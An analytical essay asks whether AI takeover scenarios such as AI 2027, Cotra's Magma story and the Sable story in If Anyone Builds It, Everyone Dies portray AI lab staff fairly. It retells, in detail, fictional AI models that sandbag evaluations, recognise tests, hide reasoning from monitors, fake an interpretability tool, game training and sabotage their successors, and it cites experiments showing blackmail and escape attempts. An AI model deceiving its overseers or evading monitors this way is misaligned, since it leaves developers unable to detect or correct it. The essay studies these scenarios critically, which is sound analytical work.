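# Do AI takeover scenarios portray AI lab staff fairly?

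## The stories, and what a fair portrayal would mean

An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step story or forecast in which AI systems end up in control against human wishes. Much of the action happens inside the company that built the AI, where staff usually miss, explain away or override warning signs. Some readers object that this caricatures people who think about this danger for a living. Others object that the fictional developers are more competent than the real ones.

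The writers are mostly forecasters, AI safety researchers and former employees of AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is typical: Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen did safety research, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They chose a story because claims about the future of AI tend to be vague. They argue that a concrete account raises questions that an abstract one would miss, and lets people check years later who was right. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had a narrower purpose in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She invented a company, Magma, to work out what would happen if a lab pushed ahead as hard as it could and took only the obvious precautions against takeover.

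### Labs, safety teams and misaligned AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its engineers train a model by rewarding good performance on a huge range of tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then run experiments to find out what kind of system they have made. Much of this experimental work falls to the safety team, which tests models for dangerous goals or abilities and tries to reduce them. A test might check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or whether it gives false accounts of what it has done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, reports that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most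 such efforts remain voluntary. The safety team usually advises and executives decide, which matters for judging the stories because a story can portray one group kindly and the other harshly.

A misaligned AI has working goals that differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. The cause can be trivial. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that place had earned the same score during training, so the researchers could not tell from the score which of the two the agent had learned.

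A deceptive AI is a misaligned AI that behaves well under testing in order to hide its goals. Something very similar can happen without a mind behind it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, includes a case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating too fast, so he had the program measure each mutant in an isolated test environment and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, so that some of them still passed the test. These programs had no thoughts about Ofria, but selection favoured whatever passed his test.

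### Three links that can break

A story in which a company gives real influence to an AI that then seizes power has to explain why anyone there went along with it. As Carlsmith points out, a technology that is hard to make safe does not automatically end up in unsafe use. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would mostly not fly. Companies also have financial reasons to avoid failures. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Executives have a further motive, since a bad enough AI failure would hurt them and their families. The AI's intelligence is not enough to explain their decision unless the AI used it to fool them. The AI might also break out of the lab before anybody decided anything, but Carlsmith treats this as a less central worry.

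The company can stop in time only if a warning sign appears, the people who see it believe it, and the organisation acts on it. A warning sign here means evidence available to developers that a model may be misaligned or out of control. For the takeover to succeed, at least one of these three steps has to fail, and each kind of failure has an explanation that naturally goes with it.

The evidence link breaks when the AI hides the evidence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, describes how whoever controls a system relies on a mental picture of it that can be wrong. In one case, the developers believe that testing before release has verified the model's alignment, but the model can tell a test from real use and behaves well only when misbehavior is likely to be detected. In a related case, the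 model deliberately scores low on tests of its abilities (sandbagging), so the developers build safeguards for a weaker system than the one they have.

Part of this is already happening outside fiction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. It also lists behaviours seen in controlled experiments, including blackmail and attempted escape from the developers' servers, as possible early warnings. Researchers did catch those behaviours, so tests can still reveal misbehaviour, though less reliably. Carlsmith expects such catches to become rarer as models improve, whether or not the models become safer, because a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice. A fall in the number of catches would therefore be hard to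 interpret.

The belief link breaks when individuals have the evidence, such as a test result or a memo, but explain it away. Of the three breaks, readers are most likely to find this one insulting to lab staff, and it needs more care than the other two (see below).

The action link breaks when incentives stop the institution from acting, even though its staff may completely believe the warning. Carlsmith's list of incentives to deploy includes profit, prestige, the momentum of scientific progress, the hope of curing diseases, and race pressure, which is the fear that slowing down will hand the lead to a rival company or country. He finds it plausible that at some point basically all reasonably cautious developers will know that some existing systems are liable to seek power, and that the systems will be used anyway. But he doesn't treat competition as decisive. Drug companies also compete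 fiercely, and their safety standards have not collapsed, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. Whether AI will go the same way is an empirical question.

These explanations overlap. How hard a company looks for trouble is partly a budget decision, so incentives can break the evidence link without the AI doing anything. People also sometimes prefer not to look. In Harvard Gazette's *missed opportunities* (2014), Max Bazerman, who studies why leaders fail to prevent foreseeable disasters, describes busy people who notice something odd, suspect that knowing more would not make them happier, and look no further. He asks, "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?", and thinks the answer often lies somewhere in between. In *Best In Brief*, West summarises a scheme by Bazerman and Michael Watkins that divides the work of preventing such disasters into recognition,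 prioritisation and mobilisation. That is close to the chain here, except that the middle step is ranking, so a manager can accept that a threat is real and still give it low priority.

Developers can also act on a warning without fixing the problem. Carlsmith points out that if they penalise a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. In that story, everyone takes the warning seriously and responds sensibly, but the fix removes the one symptom they were watching and may leave the problem in place.

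### Explaining a warning away

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by a laxer standard when it supports what one wants to believe. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But their wish influences which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well academically may recall more of her past successes than her failures and feel that the record supports her, without noticing that a different wish would have brought up different memories. People who cannot put together a respectable justification, however, have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. If that is right, a lab should worry most about ambiguous warnings, because those leave the most room for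 a justification.

Motivated reasoning therefore differs from both lying and ignorance. An executive who assures the government that a model is safe while privately believing the opposite is lying, but nothing has gone wrong at the belief link. An engineer whose tests all came back clean because the model recognised them as tests is unaware of the problem and has no contrary evidence to explain away.

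A reasonable judgement on weak evidence is hard to portray fairly, because from the outside it can look identical to a bad one. Suppose that 1 in 20 models of a certain kind is misaligned, and that a detector raises an alarm on 80% of the misaligned ones and 20% of the sound ones. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After one alarm the odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, so a manager who says "probably a false alarm" is correct. A second independent alarm raises the probability to about 46%, and a third to about 77%. A manager who starts again from 1 in 20 each time will give the same sensible-sounding answer to all three alarms, though by the third it is badly wrong.

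The alarms may not be independent, though. If one harmless quirk of the model sets off all three detectors, the later alarms add little evidence, and the manager may have been right all along. Honest people can disagree about whether the alarms are independent, and about the starting estimate of 1 in 20. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think loss of control is implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome, so a low starting estimate does not make a developer foolish. But even a 17% chance of misalignment could be far too high to carry on with if the stakes are large enough. A lab manager who has seen one alarm faces a smaller version of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early risks locking in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

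One way to tell motivated reasoning from fair doubt is to ask whether the same manager would accept an equally noisy test as proof that the model is safe. If so, the manager is holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. Outsiders can rarely run this check, and even psychologists have had trouble telling the two apart. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s explained all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. Perhaps people drew flattering conclusions because their prior beliefs made those conclusions plausible. Similarly, an engineer might discount an alarm simply because the last hundred were false. Still, motives of some kind do seem to make a difference. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements showed less bias, provided they knew this before they saw the information.

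In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about science, notes that even expert scientists at least sometimes bend careful analysis towards the results they hope for. He adds that seeing motivated reasoning only in one's opponents may itself be motivated reasoning. That could apply to anyone who sees it in every lab executive and in none of the labs' critics.

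### When a portrayal becomes a caricature

A caricature gives a group an exaggerated trait, presents it as typical and makes the plot depend on it. That suggests asking three questions about a takeover story. Do real members of the group show the trait? Does the story present it as typical? Would the plot fail without it?

Answering the question about real people requires sources beyond the text of a story: testimony from people who worked at the labs, the record of what the labs did, and evidence on how people behave in comparable jobs. The evidence also has to be about the role portrayed, because proof that executives discount warnings would be weak evidence about safety researchers.

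A scenario may depict one possible company without claiming that it is typical. *AI 2027* uses a fictional company to avoid singling out a real one, and describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. Cotra assumes that Magma, the company in her scenario, races ahead and makes only a naive safety effort, but she says that she does not make these assumptions because she believes them. She also deliberately sets aside the question of how people would respond to warning signs. It would therefore be a misreading to quote Magma as her opinion of real labs. There may also be good reason to choose an unrepresentative company for a disaster story. Carlsmith argues that as more developers become able to build dangerous systems, the chance grows that at least some of them will be overconfident or careless, even if many are not.

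This defence is only partial, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors also call their scenario their best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy. A best guess about the field's leading company implies a claim about how people there would probably behave, whatever the company is called.

To test whether a plot depends on the staff's faults, we can replace them with people who take every warning seriously and see whether the AI still wins. If the AI hid the evidence completely, it still wins, and the plot didn't need the original characters' faults. If the new staff prevent the takeover, the plot depends on those faults, and the portrayal is fair only if real staff have them. Some stories fall in between: managers dismiss the warnings, but race pressure would have kept the company going anyway. The argument of such a story holds without the foolish managers, though the people they stand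 for might still have grounds for complaint.

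## How AI 2027 portrays the staff of OpenBrain

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, leads a race to build AI that can do AI research. Its American rivals are 3–9 months behind, and a Chinese company called DeepCent keeps up with the help of spies. OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each helping to build the next, and by September 2027 its human staff can barely follow the work. *AI 2027* names none of the staff. It describes people only as groups (the safety team, the leadership, the rank and file, and the officials from Washington) and portrays some groups much more favorably than others.

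From January 2027 in the scenario, only a small group called the "silo" knows what OpenBrain's newest model can do. The silo has 250 members, of whom 50 come from the government and 200 are OpenBrain staff. The staff include 10 executives, 140 people who make the models more capable, 25 who work on security and monitoring, and 15 who test for dangerous abilities. The other 10 are alignment researchers, whose job is to give the models the intended goals, and they are the silo's only specialists in that problem when the crisis arrives.

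### Before the crisis

AI 2027 portrays the safety team as having the right worry from the start. In late 2025, the team trains Agent-1 to follow the Spec, a document that sets out the model's goals and rules, then wonders whether the model is honest or has only learned to be honest about what testers can check. To find out, the team would have to read the model's internal workings, which nobody can do well enough yet. Meanwhile, the company reassures the government that it has "aligned" the model to refuse malicious requests.

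In January 2027 the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped and wanted to. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, mainly to use it for its own research, and AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing this decision. AI 2027 also complains in a footnote that OpenBrain cites the model's ability to speed up AI research as a reason to tell the public less. Safety researchers had worried about that ability because it makes events harder for humans to follow.

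Possibly the most important decision comes in March, and *AI 2027* doesn't describe anyone arguing about it. Earlier models reasoned in written English, which gave researchers a good idea of what a model was doing. OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in "neuralese" instead, long lists of numbers that carry far more information than English but that people can't read. According to *AI 2027*, if real AIs are still reasoning in mostly faithful English at this stage, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic. Scott Alexander, the blogger on the team, hopes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that researchers who face this choice will remember it as the one that doomed humanity in the scenario. If he's right, OpenBrain weakens its own evidence about what its models are thinking months before any of them starts to scheme, simply because the change makes the product better.

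In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team cannot tell by April whether Agent-3 is honest. The model flatters users, covers up failures, and early in training sometimes invents data. The team trains it to be honest and then catches fewer incidents, but this could mean either that Agent-3 lies less or that it hides its lies better. The researchers also disagree about what the model is trying to do, and some doubt that "true goals" is the right concept.

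The safety team does have other tests, which *AI 2027* describes in some detail. They build deliberately misaligned models and try out their safety methods on them, but the methods fail on the worst cases, in which the models behave during training and then misbehave in use. They also set traps, such as telling Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave and seeing whether its answers change. By this point, though, Agent-3 is smart enough to guess that it may be in a trap. None of this is evidence that Agent-3 is scheming, but if it were, the team would probably miss it.

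OpenBrain's general attitude in AI 2027 is that it takes the concerns seriously, that its methods seem to work in practice, and that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers". The last step is a mistake, because a clean test result tells you almost nothing if the test would come back clean whether or not the model is safe. OpenBrain counts such results as evidence of safety and asks the doubters for proof. Still, the optimists aren't obviously foolish about Agent-3, the model they have at the time. AI 2027 guesses that Agent-3 is misaligned but not plotting against anyone, so the staff who believe in April that nothing is scheming against them are right.

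Agent-3 also reinforces the staff's confidence, because it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to. When staff ask it about the AI race, it gives a sober-sounding answer that there are theoretical worries but current methods are working well so far. AI 2027 explains that the company's internal narrative favours optimism and denounces "doomerism", and that training has implicitly taught the models to agree with it. So the staff hear their own opinion from a system that knows more machine learning than most of them do, and they could easily mistake it for an independent one.

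In May the Department of Defense requires security clearances for anyone who works on the models. Some non-Americans and people with suspect politics lose their positions, as do AI safety sympathisers, who it is feared might leak. The aim is secrecy, not to suppress arguments for safety, but the team loses some of the people most likely to make those arguments. Around the same time, OpenBrain avoids keeping a promise to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment by interpreting "deployment" to mean only external deployment.

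The summer has two more episodes of this kind. OpenBrain gives a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to outside evaluators a week before its public release. They retrain it on public data about biological weapons and find that it looks alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway, though the hosted version strongly resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. Then in August the President, who is used to flatterers who later betray him, asks whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, though nobody at the company knows that to be true. AI 2027 leaves open whether whoever briefed the President was lying or had come to believe it.

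### The memo and the committee

Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, plans to build its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec, and it quietly does bad work on the few alignment projects that might expose it. OpenBrain catches it. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is very plausible a real company would not, so at this point the scenario may well give the staff more success than it predicts for a real company.

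The alignment researchers have two main pieces of evidence against Agent-4. The first comes from adding random noise to copies of it. Noise should make a model worse at everything, but these copies get better at some alignment tasks, as one would expect if the original had been putting effort into failing them. The second comes from probes, which are detectors trained to recognise the internal activity that accompanies bad behaviour. They keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The researchers present these findings in a memo and, in a series of tense meetings, ask the company to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design something more transparent, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

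In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. After a public backlash, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the CEO but backs off when employees protest. This is the only rank-and-file revolt before the story splits. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Executives and other researchers argue for continuing. The CEO "feigns neutrality" and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

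AI 2027 uses the word "feigns" to describe the CEO, but a CEO who was honestly torn could propose the same compromise to the same committee, with the same result. This is one of several places where the narration is harsher on the leadership than the plot requires.

### Could a sensible person have voted to continue?

The authors give the unworried side four arguments, and they vary a lot in quality.

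The complaint about false positives is a good one, because the probes do raise false alarms in this story, and for all OpenBrain knows, every alarm so far has been false. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since Agent-4 does alignment research and has to think about deception and takeover as part of its job. But the same thoughts sometimes turn up while it is doing other work, and the noise experiment, which uses a different method, is also evidence of misalignment. Dismissing each anomaly separately is the same mistake the manager makes by going back to the starting odds after every alarm.

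The evidence is also circumstantial, as AI 2027 acknowledges, but this matters less than it seems to. A court needs direct proof because it presumes innocence, but a company deciding whether to leave a system in charge of its own cybersecurity has no reason to make that presumption, particularly when its researchers have already found that current methods would probably miss a scheming AI.

The third argument is that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm, because Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacenters. This is hard to defend, since Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors, they can't read its neuralese, and it runs the network security. OpenBrain allocates 1% of its computing power to monitoring, which AI 2027 estimates is enough to check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. A sensible person might have believed this argument about Agent-3 in the spring, but would believe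 it about Agent-4 only if they had stopped examining it during the summer.

The position of DeepCent, the rival, affects what to do about Agent-4, but not whether Agent-4 is misaligned. Suppose a committee member thinks that a pause has a 50% chance of handing control of the future to China, that this would be half as bad as an AI takeover, and that if Agent-4 is misaligned, continuing leads to takeover and pausing prevents it. The expected harm from pausing is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a takeover, so pausing is worth it only if the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned is above 25%. In the earlier example, that chance was 17% after one alarm and 46% after two independent alarms, so the vote could depend on whether a member thinks the probes and the noise test are independent. All these figures are invented, and somebody less afraid of China would get a much lower threshold.

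In AI 2027, the way OpenBrain's leaders use the argument about competition with China is more suspicious than the argument itself. In October, they say they can't pause because their lead is only two months and a treaty seems too unlikely to count on, although China had made overtures in August and got nowhere. In November, in the worse of the two endings, the lead has grown to three months and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. Either position might be defensible, but since they treat both a small lead and a larger one as reasons to continue, they seem to have decided to continue before considering the reasons.

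### Two votes apart

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when the committee votes on Agent-4. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so only two of the ten members need to change sides. *AI 2027* attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears. But the leak and the backlash come before the split, so in both endings the same people vote with the same evidence and after the same public pressure.

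In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's leadership is "all-too-easily convinced" that it has dealt with the problem. Staff change the Spec and retrain the model a little, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful. The safety team keeps investigating. When weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's claims as lies, the researchers ask it to explain itself. It gives needlessly confusing answers and pretends that the work is too complicated for humans, which is more believable because some of it really is. The team sends more urgent memos, but the company ignores them, as it has ignored many others.

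After Agent-5 arrives in November, the staff have much less evidence to judge by. Agent-5 works out which evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. People who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists. By the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control, and in 2030 the AIs' joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

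AI 2027 says in an appendix that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since the committee had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad had happened since. The story therefore relies on how willing the people in charge already were to believe this, rather than on Agent-5 being a superhuman persuader whom no staff could have resisted.

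In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates Agent-4 before shutting it down. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies used to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies the available expertise by five and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks them the same questions about their research. The copies settle on the same basic excuse but can't coordinate on the details, so their lies contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the team discovers that it has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and has been hiding this to control its successor.

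In AI 2027, "enough" evidence means enough for OpenBrain's leadership. A footnote adds that it would be "far more than enough evidence for most people". AI 2027 thus says outright that these leaders are harder to convince than an ordinary person, which comes closer than anything else in the text to giving a group an exaggerated trait.

This ending may not be possible, because Agent-4 runs the company's security and should be able to see the lock coming and prepare a way out. Perhaps the committee manages to decide without Agent-4 noticing, or perhaps Agent-4 is much worse at office politics than at AI research. If neither is true, good judgement in October comes too late, and the decisions that mattered were the earlier ones that put Agent-4 in charge of security.

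### "Sociopaths", and a second gamble

The ending in which humanity survives is also unflattering. After the slowdown, the President merges the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, and a group of executives and officials ends up controlling the AIs. AI 2027 describes the group as full of big egos and conflicts, and says that a few members fantasise about taking over the world. Nobody acts on this. "Some of the people in a position to act aren't sociopaths", AI 2027 explains, while others are, but fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. It also helps that the new models reason in English again, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide.

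Taken by itself, the word "sociopaths" is one of the clearest caricatures in AI 2027. However, the passage is about people at the very top of a merged national project, including government officials, and not about the safety team or ordinary engineers. Its footnote is also more perceptive than the main text. There, AI 2027 says that the people who want power don't think of themselves as wanting it. An executive thinks that the President may soon make the AIs loyal to himself, so somebody had better act first. The President thinks that nobody elected the CEO. Neither has to be a sociopath to reason like this, and the footnote fairly portrays motivated reasoning in people who believe they are preventing something worse.

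Something similar happens in China, where DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders a quick fix that seems good to everyone in the room. AI 2027 adds that the science is so young that one can find at least one expert to call almost anything safe.

OpenBrain gambles again in April 2028. Its new system, Safer-4, is far smarter than any human. The safety case for it seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it, and the researchers know they wouldn't discover a mistake until it was too late. Some of them beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. The decision-makers override their worried staff for the same reason as in the race ending, but this time Safer-4 really is aligned. They also have better grounds than before, because hundreds of researchers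 have worked on the problem and built Safer-4 on earlier models whose reasoning they could read. Even so, the good ending comes about without leaders learning to stop when their safety staff ask them to.

### What the authors say about it

AI 2027 gives its clearest diagnosis in an appendix on how the models' goals develop. It says OpenBrain's employees failed to align their AI because they could not tell success from failure well enough and because the decision-makers were not willing enough to give up performance for safety. The first reason is a limit of the science that would trouble even the most conscientious staff, while the second is a criticism of the decision-makers.

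AI 2027 stresses that neither ending is a recommendation. The race ending was written first, based on what seemed most plausible to its writers. The slowdown ending was then written as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 presents slowing down as the better choice, but it describes that ending as muddling through by luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and it calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic.

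*AI 2027* cites as its sources experience at OpenAI, about 25 tabletop exercises, and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Most fiction about technology companies draws on much less, but it is harder to say how well these sources support the details of the portrayal. People who play a CEO for an afternoon don't answer to shareholders or risk their careers, and they may behave as they imagine a CEO would. The exercise would then reproduce the stereotype it was supposed to check. Experts can also comment on a draft without endorsing its characters.

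*AI 2027* makes its most direct claim about real staff in a footnote. Based on the authors' personal conversations, it reports that most people at frontier AI companies don't seem to think they will need to slow down at all. It doesn't say how many people the authors spoke to or what jobs those people had. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the leading company might put much more effort into catching a scheming AI than OpenBrain does, or much less. It also invites the companies to publish their own scenarios.

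In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that if AI progresses as fast as the scenario depicts, there will be no time for popular campaigns or legislation. Safety will then depend on how much lab leaders care, how skilled the alignment team is, and how loudly ordinary employees complain. He opposes campaigns to get safety-minded people to quit AI companies and wonders whether more of them should join, though he warns that he hasn't checked this idea with people who know more. He would be unlikely to take these positions if he held lab staff in contempt or thought their efforts made no difference.

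### Is it a caricature?

The safety researchers have the least to complain about. They ask good questions in 2025, spot the pattern in 2027, and propose a reasonable plan. Their faults are that they are few, rely too heavily on Agent-3's research, and are prone enough to groupthink that bringing in outsiders helps. Real teams are plausibly small. AI 2027 estimates that, at the time of writing, each frontier company had between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman AI. The plot doesn't depend on the researchers being blind to the problem. Ideal researchers in their place would write the same memo and lose the same vote, unless they were skilled enough to find proof beforehand. In the slowdown ending, the proof exists, but finding it takes extra people and a locked memory bank, which only the committee can provide.

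The charge has more substance for the executives. They reassure the government about things they don't know, feign neutrality and accept fixes too easily. AI 2027 also presents this as typical, since OpenBrain is meant to be a best guess at the leading company. The same trait shows in how the company handles security, where no AI deceived anyone about the risk. OpenBrain's security staff are highly capable, but in early 2026 the company mostly stops them from adopting any policy that might slow research, and a year later China steals Agent-2.

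The race ending of AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain's leaders not taking warnings seriously. The October vote perhaps doesn't require this, since race pressure and an honest estimate of the odds could produce six votes for continuing. But afterwards the leaders have to treat the disappearance of the warning signs as proof that the problem is fixed, ignore a growing number of memos, and turn down a treaty while they are ahead. Executives who took the warnings seriously would probably have stopped during those weeks, before Agent-5 was in a position to fake the evidence. The plot's dependence on this trait doesn't show whether real executives have it.

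The officials come late to the subject, think mostly about China, and impose the clearance rules that reduce the number of safety sympathisers. But the President asks the right question in August and gets a false answer, so he can hardly be said to have ignored a warning at that stage. By October the officials have heard the researchers in person and no longer have that excuse. *AI 2027* doesn't record whether the government members or the executives carried the vote, but a few more cautious officials would have been enough to reverse it. In August, government and company representatives had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where something suspicious turned up, but when something did a month later, they held meetings instead of using it.

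## How other takeover scenarios portray developers

The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on leaders taking the disappearance of warning signs as good news. Other takeover stories depend less on bad judgement, and in a few of them it hardly matters who works at the companies. When writers portray developers as careless, some are predicting carelessness, while others assume it for the sake of argument.

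### Magma, careless by assumption

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. "Racing forward" means AI companies aggressively train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined. "Naive safety effort" means the companies work hard on making models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. The third assumption, "HFDT scales far", is technical. HFDT stands for human feedback on diverse tasks, a method in which a company trains one large network on many kinds of work and rewards it largely according to what human judges think of the results. The assumption is that the company can eventually get a system that does frontier science on its own just by making the network bigger and the tasks harder.

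Cotra finds the technical assumption plausible enough to examine, but she uses the two about the companies only as a starting point for discussion. She says her exact story is very unlikely, because she expects slower progress and many specialised models. But she says a more realistic version would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions.

Magma takes precautions with its model, Alex. Its researchers penalise bad answers, look for situations where Alex still misbehaves, train it on similar ones and then test it on examples they held back. Cotra also considers what happens if Magma hires more thoughtful judges, makes Alex explain its choices, and builds artificial situations that tempt it to cheat. She expects these measures to succeed in the sense that, eventually, no test Magma can devise will show Alex doing anything wrong.

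Cotra is not reassured, because deceiving the judges can earn Alex more reward than complete honesty. Alex is good enough at research to know that it is a model in training and to understand how its judges' views affect their ratings. The judges are sometimes wrong, and then a false answer that they believe earns more than a true one. Cotra's example is the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Suppose that complete honesty earns a total reward H, and that training contains n situations in which Alex could gain an extra g by deceiving the judges without getting caught. Deceiving them only in those situations earns H + ng, which is more than H whenever n is above zero. If Magma removes every such situation, the two policies tie. Better judges and cleverer traps make n smaller, but Cotra thinks that making it zero would take particularly clever training methods, extraordinary caution,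 or both. She calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game".

The argument assumes that training will find the policy with the higher reward. Some people have told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy, so training could settle on it even if it earns somewhat less reward. She isn't convinced, though she agrees that training may fall short of the optimum in strange ways. If those people are right, Magma's ordinary precautions might be good enough, and her story would need a different explanation for the disaster.

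While Alex is in the lab, its deceptions do limited damage. Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, and its staff are soon like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They can see that profits are rising but can't judge individual decisions, and at some point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by pleasing the people who run it. Cotra expects much the same if Alex wants something other than reward, since human control would get in the way of most goals. If Magma catches a failed attempt and penalizes Alex heavily, Alex mainly learns to wait for a better opportunity.

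So the plot depends heavily on Magma's carelessness, and Cotra doesn't claim that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid. She thinks it might be safer for a more careful company to train on the model's internal computation instead of only its behaviour, or to develop methods that let human supervision keep up with a smarter system. But she says there was no strong evidence at the time that supervision could reliably keep up.

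Towards the end, Cotra comes closer to describing real people. Many safety researchers hope that labs will race until they reach a danger zone and then become careful. She is less optimistic because she thinks someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will probably keep going, and everyone else will feel pressure to beat them. The evidence may also stay ambiguous for years, since a fall in observed misbehaviour could mean either that the model is safe or that it anticipates the tests. Meanwhile, the model may be helping to cure diseases, and whoever stops using it may lose a huge economic or military advantage. She thinks people may need unmistakable evidence before they are willing to stop, and might never get it. A company that is deeply committed to safety in general, and has stopped its models from making prejudiced remarks and deleting codebases, could deploy Alex with a clear conscience.

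Cotra left relaxing the assumptions to her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who did so in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He keeps the names Magma and Alex but makes the company take the danger of takeover seriously. His Magma tries to read and alter Alex's internal states, has AI systems check each other, restricts what some of them know or aim at, and looks for ways to help its supervisors keep up with the systems they supervise. He thinks that even a careful company faces a serious risk of takeover, but that takeover is not inevitable and taking the risk more seriously will probably reduce it. On this view, the quality of the staff matters a great deal, so it is important to portray them accurately.

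In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky also describes the dilemma of a cautious company that has to move fast enough to stay ahead of incautious ones without becoming incautious itself. Such a company might take a risk that would look reckless if it had no competitors.

### Galvanic, careful on purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell the story of an AI called Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They made its fictional developer, Galvanic, fairly careful. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have thought the AI won only because they were cynical about AI companies. They therefore put Galvanic at "the more paranoid end of the spectrum", with AI supervisors to watch the model and honeypots,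 which are traps that offer it a chance to misbehave.

The organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story in a video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compiled by the video's makers, collects passages from the book. In these passages, Galvanic has trained its models not to escape, using half a dozen clever tricks that it has validated on earlier models. Unlike those models, Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of words, and can think as a single mind on 200,000 computer chips at once. It spends sixteen hours on a set of mathematics problems, producing over a trillion of these vectors. At one word per vector, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much.

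During the run, Sable develops so many new ways of thinking that its thoughts become something like a different language, and the trick that should have alerted Galvanic fails. Sable solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, because it would attract attention. It also shapes its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the habits it wants to keep. Later, when Galvanic makes a smaller version of the model, copies of Sable break in and replace it with the version they prefer.

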